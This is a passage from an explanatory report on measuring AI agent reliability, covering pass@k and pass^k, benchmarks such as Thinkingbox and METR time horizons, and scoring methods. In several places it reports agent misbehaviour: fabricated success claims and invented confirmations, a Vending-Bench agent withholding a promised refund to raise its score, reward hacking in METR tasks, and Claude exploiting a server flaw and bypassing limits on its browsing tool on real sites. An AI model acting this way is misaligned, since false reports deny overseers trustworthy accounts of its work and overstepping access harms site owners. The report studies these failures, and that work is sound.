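Checking only the final state can also reward false reports made along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool blocked the delivery of some audio clips because the agent lacked permission. One agent apologised, and the other claimed it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered them, and both received full marks. Training a model with such a checker would not favour the truthful reply.

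### When fabrication starts

Two of the studies described earlier seem to disagree about when agents begin to invent results. Kaynar and colleagues, who made tools fail on purpose, found that most fabrication began when the agent first encountered bad data. Zhao and colleagues place it later. They found fabricated success in 26% of their 1,184 failed runs, including runs where fabrication was not the agent's main activity. In 84% of cases, it began at or after the point of no return, and the median start was at that point.

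Kaynar and colleagues counted any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, such as a total from an incomplete list of orders, even if the agent had no reason to doubt it. Zhao and colleagues instead counted claims of success that rested on fake evidence. An agent that can't reach the payment tool and makes up a confirmation number would fit their definition.

The timing is also partly a result of how the point of no return is defined, as the point after which the agent never makes a correct repair. An agent that has begun to invent evidence has usually stopped trying to repair the task, so fabrication will tend to coincide with the point of no return even if the run could still have been saved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The timing fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Restarting runs from just before the fabrication would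 be a better test.

Both kinds of fabrication can occur in one run. For example, an incomplete lookup might leave out an earlier refund for the kettle, so the agent tells the customer that the refund is still due and pays it again. The agent then discovers the duplicate payment, finds that it can't reverse it, and reports that the payment has been cancelled. Bad data caused the false statement to the customer, and the agent invented the cancellation only once it had no way to undo the payment.

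The two errors also need different remedies. A required evidence field may prevent the invented cancellation, because the agent has no confirmation to cite. It would do little about the incomplete lookup, which the agent could cite without fabricating anything. Only a separate count of the customer's refunds would reveal that error.

### Letting the agent decide when to stop

If a loop ends when the agent says it has finished, the agent is checking its own work. Suppose it accepts all its correct attempts and 47% of its wrong ones, the rate in Advani's shop runs. On requests that it gets right 70% of the time, about 83% of the refunds it reports as complete would be correct, by the formula for imperfect checkers. On requests that it gets right 10% of the time, only about 19% would be. More attempts can't improve either figure.

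Retries that depend on an agent's own report also miss false successes, which are the most important failures to find. Agents succeeded in 78% of Advani's shop runs. If a loop had retried every failure in which the agent did not clearly claim success, and every retry had worked, the success rate would have risen to just under 90%. In all the remaining failures, the agent would have clearly claimed success. In *RUIBench*, automatic retries lowered the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion from 87.5% to 75.0%, but they did not raise the success rate.

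An agent can also fail to notice that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models in simulated physical environments. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported completion and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes. A refund agent that keeps going after it has issued a refund might issue the same one again.

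A separate judge, rather than the agent, can decide when to stop. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge given only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Those figures cover only false claims, so a judge that rejected every claim would score 100%. The second model behind Claude Code's goal command receives only the conversation, so a confident summary may mislead it. A script that queries the ledger would catch a missing payment, but it would need the record of the run to catch a payment made without an identity check.

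## Benchmarks that run each task many times

Running each task many times can show whether an agent always fails on one kind of task, such as those involving gift cards, or fails equally often but at random. Benchmarks that do this usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

### Two ways to score repeated runs

Suppose the shop runs one refund request n times, starting from the same copy of its systems each time, and the agent succeeds s times. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those runs. Of these groups, C(n − s, k) contain only failures and C(s, k) contain only successes, so the usual estimates are

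pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent runs a task ten times and succeeds eight times, the runs can form 120 different groups of three. Only two runs failed, so every group includes a success and pass@3 is 1. All three runs succeeded in 56 of the groups, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. A benchmark's score on each measure is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

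An agent can fail all three attempts even when its estimated pass@3 is 1. Ten runs with two failures give that estimate, because any three of those runs include at least one success. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, three attempts will all fail 0.8% of the time. The formulas give the right answer on average over many tests, but can be wrong in any one test.

Some reports estimate pass^k with the shortcut (s/n)^k, which gives 0.51 here. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this estimate is too high on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and is run twice. The shortcut gives 100% if both runs succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and 25% if only one does, which happens half the time. It gives 0% if both fail, so its average is 37.5%.

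pass@k suits work that an agent can redo freely under a dependable check, such as writing a patch against good tests. A customer with a broken kettle gets one run, so that customer's chance of a correct refund is pass@1, the average success rate. pass^k matters to the shop, because it is the chance that k customers with the same request will all get the right refund.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. The gift-card agent scores 80% on both pass@3 and pass^3, while the agent that fails at random scores 99.2% on pass@3 and 51.2% on pass^3. The shop should prefer the agent that fails at random if it has a perfect checker and free restarts. Otherwise it should prefer the gift-card agent, because the shop can send gift-card refunds to a person.

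### From τ-bench to Thinkingbox

Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimate for programming problems in 2021. Noah Shinn, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who had earlier led the work on Reflexion and ReAct respectively, introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. *Beyond pass@1* reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but 25% in all eight runs. (The paper labels the second figure "pass@8", but pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1.) If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have produced eight successes in a row about 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

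*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with more tasks and more runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from five simulated businesses: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives some facts only when the agent asks. After each run, a program compares the database with the single correct final state, so a missing change or an extra refund counts as a failure. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times.

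| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, as published | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 ranked first of the 18 models on pass@20. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on pass^20 but ninth on pass@20. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra on pass^20 is within the margin of error, but its lead over Kimi-K3 is far outside it.

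The published pass^20 figures use the shortcut. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model passed every time. Kimi-K3 did so on 68 of 507 tasks, which gives 13.4% rather than the published 17.6%. For Opus 5, the unbiased estimate is still 47.5%. Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

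GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the two imaginary refund agents. Their single-run scores differ by a point, but Astra gave mixed results on 129 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 408. A company using Astra could identify the kinds of request it never completes and assign them to people. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over most of the benchmark, so a company couldn't separate them out in this way, but retries would improve Kimi-K3's results more than Astra's.

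To get that gain, a company would need a good checker, but the obvious signs of success are unreliable. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. A checker that accepted any run in which the agent ended the conversation normally, made at least one change to the records, and received no error from its last tool call would have accepted 67% of them.

Training can also improve one measure while barely changing another. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on separate tasks in the same environment. Single-run success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and pass^5 and pass^20 rose too, but pass@5 and pass@20 hardly changed. The model had mostly become more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Its success rate fell on 28 of the 104 bank tasks, even though the average across those tasks rose by 14.5 points.

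Some failures in Thinkingbox may be caused by the simulated customers rather than the agent. Two models checked 19,390 of the customers' replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory facts. The rate was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% with GPT-5.4. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of the flags, so the true rate is probably lower. But a single misleading reply can make an agent fail a task on pass^20 even if it succeeds in the other 19 runs, so pass^20 is much more sensitive to such faults than pass@1.

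The benchmark can also be too lenient. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the grading doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that pays the right refund but tells the customer the wrong amount still passes.

### Four kinds of reliability

pass^k covers only whether an agent's success is repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a wider definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into twelve metrics.

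| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task are alike | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives a change in conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
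| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Compliance, severity of harm |

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination in a single number.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used GAIA's 165 research tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. The audit had found mistakes in the other 24 airline tasks, which matters for any older result on the full set. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

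Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k.

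Reliability lags behind accuracy partly because of how the study measures reliability. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent's success rate on a task improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency score therefore falls from 0.64 to 0. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what an agent will do, but it means that a model can look less reliable while it is learning to solve hard tasks. The scores for tool faults and changed data formats also couldn't rise much, because they were already near their maximum for most models.

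The number of runs also affects the consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0 over an unlimited number of runs, but it scores 0.2 on average over five, because a small number of runs rarely splits evenly between successes and failures. Scores from five runs and from twenty are therefore not directly comparable.

Rabanser and colleagues set the randomness of the models' word choice to zero where they could, so the models might be less consistent at the settings developers normally use. They also tested only one harness per benchmark. The evidence of slow progress is strong for these two set-ups, but a harness built for consistency might do better.

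### Longer tasks and added memory

*Beyond pass@1* ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. The tasks take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. In the plain ReAct harness, average single-run success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks and about 24 percentage points lower on the longest.

The kind of work mattered as much as the length. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score on programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44 as tasks got longer, while the score on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that take a person an hour to work through need only a few tool calls. Model rankings also changed with task length, and GLM-4.5 Air went from first on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, to fourth on the longest, at 66.7%.

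The second harness let the agent write notes to itself during a run and added them to every later prompt. On the two longest groups of tasks, the notes didn't improve any model's partial-credit score. The paper counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but two of the "harmed" models lost 0.03, the same as one of the "unaffected" ones. The losses are clearer for Kimi K2.5 (0.85 to 0.71) and Mistral 24B (0.71 to 0.58).

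The likely reason is that writing and rereading notes used up steps and context that the agent needed for the task. Each run had a limit on steps and on the amount of text the model could read, so higher limits might have reduced the harm. The result concerns notes within a single run, not notes carried between attempts as in Reflexion.

The paper also introduces a "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance in success rates across long tasks by the variance across short ones. The four strongest models had the highest values, between 2.4 and 2.6, and the paper treats this as a sign of capability. Most of the factor follows from the average success rates. If a model either always passes or always fails each task, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is its average success rate. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 93.9% on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, which gives a ratio of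 2.4, close to the published 2.6. The factor therefore adds little to the success rates. Since most of the published results are single-run averages or partial-credit scores, the study is better evidence about the effect of task length than about repeatability.

### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Twenty runs of one refund request provide good evidence about that request and very little about the next one. An analysis that treats all the runs as independent will therefore make a benchmark's average look too precise. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

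(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average over tasks of ρ(1 − ρ), with ρ a task's true success rate. More runs reduce only w/N, the part due to luck within a task. More tasks reduce both parts.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when the analysis grouped the runs by task, and 2.5 points when it wrongly treated the 400 runs as independent. That mistake would shrink the 95% margin of error from about 14 points to 5. The shop presumably wants to know about requests it hasn't tested. If it cared only about the 20 it tested, differences between tasks wouldn't matter and the standard error would be about 2 points.

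The same formula can help the shop plan a test. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in the simulation, and the shop can do 400 runs.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Expected standard error of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

For a fixed total number of runs, running each task once gives the most precise average but no information about consistency, because an unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k runs of each task. Running 100 tasks four times each may be a sensible compromise for a team that wants to measure both.

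Li and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its runs. Their 95% interval for Claude Opus 5's single-run success is 62.8% to 70.2%, about 3.7 points either way. Treating its 10,140 runs as independent would have given a margin of only 0.9 points. GPT-5.4's 65.4% lies well within the wider interval, so there is no clear leader on that measure.

A perfect record on one task is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would pass 20 runs in a row about 5% of the time, so 20 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 14%. More runs or tasks won't show how well an agent handles customers' requests if the tasks don't resemble those requests.

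### What counts as one attempt

All these measures depend on an attempt meaning the same thing for every agent, which may not be true when agents run in loops. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of independent runs, and its harness secretly checks each result with the benchmark's own grader and restarts the task after a failure, up to twice. If the whole sequence is counted as one attempt, pass@1 appears to rise from 80% to 99.2%, and pass^20 from about 1% to 85%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

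A benchmark can legitimately allow retries if the agent will have the same ones in deployment. An agent that will rerun a customer's request after reading an error message should do so in the benchmark too, and the whole loop counts as one attempt. But the agent should have only the information it would have in deployment, and any money it pays on a failed try should stay recorded in the simulated ledger.

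Retries of individual model requests matter less. The software behind Thinkingbox resends a request up to five times if the server is temporarily unavailable. This doesn't change any records or give the agent a second try at the task, but it hides delays that a customer would notice.

Agents can also differ in how many tokens (pieces of text) they process in one attempt. On Thinkingbox's shop tasks, Claude Opus 5 processed roughly 290,000 tokens per run and GPT-5.4 roughly 115,000. Opus 5 succeeded more often (80.7% against 76.3%), but GPT-5.4 could have made two attempts with the tokens Opus 5 used for one. The second attempt might have closed the gap, depending on the checker. Comparing the models at equal cost would be fairer, since token prices also differ between models.

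Crashes in the harness or the model provider's servers can distort scores in either direction. Thinkingbox counts them as failures, which barely affects pass@20, but if 1% of runs crash, even a perfect agent's pass^20 falls to 82%. In a trial run for *Beyond pass@1*, by contrast, three models on free plans used up their daily quota on the short tasks before reaching the long ones. The missing long tasks raised their apparent success by up to 15%, and the researchers replaced the models before the main study.

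A shop estimating the reliability of its service should include crashes, because a customer misses out on a refund whether the model or the server failed. Someone choosing between models should see crashes reported separately from the model's failures. *Beyond pass@1* recommends publishing the completion rate, the share of planned runs that finished without an infrastructure error. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the numbers of retries, tool calls and tokens alongside success rates.

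For an agent that works in loops, a report should therefore state:

- how many tasks there were, where they came from, and how many times each agent ran each one
- what counted as one attempt, including the maximum number of retries and what information started a retry
- whether the environment returned to its starting state between retries as well as between runs
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and how much of them each agent used
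- how many runs crashed, and whether the scores include them
- which formula produced pass^k, and whether the margins of error allow for differences between tasks

The most useful addition would be the number of successes on each task. A reader can use those counts to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs, and to see whether failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request or spread across all of them.

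## Benchmarks of long tasks

Developers give agents some tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, such as building a program from a written specification. An agent is very unlikely to complete so many steps without a mistake, so its score depends partly on how well it corrects itself. The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need.

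### Measuring a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then has the agent attempt every task at least six times in separate runs, and marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

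p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t. The horizon h is the length at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten to twenty. The curve also gives the horizon for other success rates, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

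The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

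### From one hour to 27

The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

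METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, so growth has sped up, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

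Doubling the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

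### What longer horizons say about correction

The score reflects how well the agent corrects its own mistakes. If an agent writes a faulty program, reads the error message and repairs the fault before it reaches the limit on time or tokens, the run passes. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that never revised its work would complete few such tasks. The score also depends on the harness, which METR chooses for each model using a separate set of tasks, so a horizon describes a model and harness together.

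Longer horizons are evidence that correction during a run works better than it did in 2025, because a lower rate of mistakes probably can't explain the whole increase. If a 27-hour task takes 1,000 steps, an agent that never repaired its mistakes could make only about one per 1,400 steps and still succeed half the time. In the annotated runs of earlier agents, 3% to 5% of correct steps were followed by a wrong one.

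A horizon doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from correction, though. The agent from the three-state model, which makes a mistake on 3% of its steps and repairs five out of six, has roughly the same horizon as one that makes a mistake on only 0.5% and repairs none. But the first agent makes six times as many mistakes, and any of them might delete a file or pay a customer twice before the agent repairs it, so the shop would much prefer the second agent.

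The score also doesn't distinguish skill from luck within a run. An agent passes whether it finds the fault or tries random edits until one works. METR gives no credit for a lucky restart, however, because it averages the separate runs instead of keeping the best one.

### The 80% horizon and the half-life model

A shop can't use an agent that fails half the time, so it needs to know how the horizon shrinks at higher success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate halves with every additional h of task length:

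p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25), so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord points out that the failure rate would be constant if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. This is the same assumption as in the p^N model, which has no recovery from failure.

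The table tests the rule on METR's estimates. The figures for the first study come from Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The last row comes from METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in the first study | about 1 hour | about 15 minutes | 0.25 |
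| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.1 |

Every ratio is below 0.32, and the newest model has the lowest. This suggests that agents have improved less at 80% reliability than at 50%, though part of the pattern may come from the fitted curve, which is sensitive to occasional failures on very short tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the curve dropped more steeply on hard tasks because there were no longer failures on easy ones to fit. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, which raises the ratio to at least 0.22.

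METR also compared several curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best one used the same slope for every model, which would make the ratio the same as well. A survival curve that includes Ord's rule as a special case did about as well as METR's standard curve. The data therefore don't clearly show that the ratio has fallen, and they don't determine its value precisely.

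A ratio below 0.32 means that the failure rate per minute is lower on longer tasks. This could be because agents recover from early mistakes, or because they fail faster on some tasks than on others. Suppose an agent never recovers from mistakes and follows Ord's rule exactly, but with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and nine hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is 2.5 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. GPT-5 completed many tasks either every time or never, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large.

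The choice of curve matters most for short tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, Ord's rule predicts that an agent will complete 99.5% of five-minute tasks. METR's standard curve, with the slope implied by the last row of the table, predicts about 95%. If a shop's agent handled 1,000 five-minute refunds, it would fail on about 5 under Ord's rule and about 50 under METR's curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

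### Work that the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The people whose completion times METR used were new to each project, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

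The November report added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real work vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run trained models.

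In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overstate what agents can do. One extrapolation put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there.

Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation, because METR's own 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a tenth to a third of that, it is roughly 3 to 9 hours. Even 3 hours is about 15 times 12 minutes, so the objection still holds in a weaker form. A company's own tasks also depend on knowledge that the agent may not have, and some may be impossible as set, an objection that Naam discusses. A low success rate on these tasks therefore doesn't show that agents are bad at correcting themselves.

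### Other ways to score long work

A pass-or-fail test is one way to score a long run, but there are others. The table shows whether each of five scoring methods would reveal a harmful detour (such as deleting a customer's record while processing a refund), a duplicated action (such as a second payment), or a lucky retry (in which the agent succeeds by chance after several failed tries).

| What the benchmark scores | Harmful detour | Duplicated action | Lucky retry |
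|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Only if the test covers what the agent damaged | Yes, if the test compares all the records | No |
| Checkpoints reached | Only if a checkpoint forbids it | Only if a checkpoint counts actions | No |
| Expert rubric, with a model as judge | Yes, if the rubric asks and the judge can see the run | Yes, on the same conditions | Sometimes, if the judge can see the failed tries |
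| Profit of a simulated business | Only if it costs the business money | Usually, as a loss | Partly, since luck evens out over many decisions |
| Human acceptance of the finished work | Rarely | Rarely | No |

When a benchmark grades the final state, the scope of the test matters most. Thinkingbox checks the whole database, so it would detect a second refund, but a test that checked only the build passed an agent that had deleted a long experiment.

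Partial credit helps on long tasks because a bare failure doesn't show how far the agent got. The refund could have four checkpoints: find the order, check the policy, pay, and confirm. An agent that stopped after the second would score 0.5. If the third checkpoint only required a payment, an agent that paid the wrong customer and then stopped would score 0.75, even though this is worse for the shop than doing nothing. Partial credit is therefore more useful to a developer looking for where runs fail than to a manager deciding whether to release the agent.

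**Rubrics.** *CHI-Bench* (2026) uses models to judge long tasks against expert rubrics. A rubric is a list of requirements, and for a refund it might include "the agent checked the customer's identity before paying" and "the agent paid once". Rubrics can cover qualities that are hard to test with a program, but the experts have to think of the harm in advance. The judge also needs the tool record, because Advani's experiments on false success showed that judges can give far too much weight to a confident closing message.

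**Simulated businesses** test whether an agent can keep a long series of decisions consistent. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine and 500 dollars, and charges it 2 dollars a day. The agent orders stock and sets prices, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2,218 dollars over five runs, compared with 844 for a person who played once, but the model's worst run ended at 476.

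In one run, the agent believed an order had arrived when it hadn't yet. When it couldn't restock the machine, it concluded the business had failed, and it later tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The model is old, but the run shows why an average can mislead, because one false belief about a delivery ruined the rest of the run. The benchmark score did reflect this failure, because the business lost money.

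An agent can also raise its score by harming others. Andon Labs, which built the benchmark, reported in 2026 that in a later version of it, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and then didn't pay it. The money it kept counted towards its score. A shop that judged its refund agent by profit would reward the same behaviour.

**Human acceptance** is the measure closest to what a client wants. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 240 freelance projects that people had done for pay, in fields such as architecture and animation. Reviewers judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6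 Astra.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, so a horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to freelance projects, which involve a different kind of work and a different standard of success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a gap between benchmark scores and acceptance. Six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of employees.

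People notice faults that automatic tests miss. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of software fixes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. All the fixes passed the tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half. But a maintainer who sees only the fix can't tell whether the agent found it on the first try or after ten failures, or what else it changed along the way.

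### Flawed graders, scarce tasks and the cost of testing

Long tasks are hard to grade correctly. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. METR says it usually did so because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to pass by reward hacking, or the scoring contained errors. METR also uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking in each new set of runs, and several people review the flagged runs.

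Grader errors matter more as agents improve. If a benchmark wrongly fails every run on 5% of its tasks, an agent that does 50% of all tasks correctly will score 47.5%, and few of its recorded failures will be grader errors. An agent that does 95% correctly will score about 90%, and about half of its recorded failures will be grader errors. Finding out why a strong agent fails therefore requires checking the grader as well as the agent.

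Older task sets also become too easy. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, with so few hard tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public cut its horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks.

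METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that longer ones were needed. By May, METR called any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. The 27-hour figure in the November report comes from newer tasks, so that warning doesn't apply to it directly, but the newer tasks will also become too short if time horizons keep doubling every few months.

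Each new set of tasks costs more than the last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. This estimate excludes the cost of designing the tasks and running the agents. A round of about 1,000 agent runs typically takes METR one to two weeks, partly because crashes and faulty tasks force restarts. To measure pass^k as Thinkingbox does, running all 228 tasks 20 times each would take 4,560 runs.

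The shop can avoid most of this expense because it doesn't need to know how long a person takes to handle a refund. Its runs are also short, so it can repeat them and have someone read the ones that passed.

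## Incidents and surveys of agents in use

Once the shop releases its agent, the payments are real and customers make requests that nobody thought to test. Real use also reveals rare faults. If the agent pays twice on one refund request in 10,000, a test of 300 requests has a 3% chance of revealing the fault, but 100,000 refunds a year will include about ten double payments.

Evidence from agents in use has gaps that experiments avoid. An incident report seldom gives the number of similar runs that went well, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from it. Nobody can rerun the same day without the agent's retries, reflection and self-correction, so it's hard to tell what these contributed. Companies also notice only some incidents and publish only some of those.

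### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites and servers during tests and internal work. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did minimal harm.

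Most of the cases fit a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

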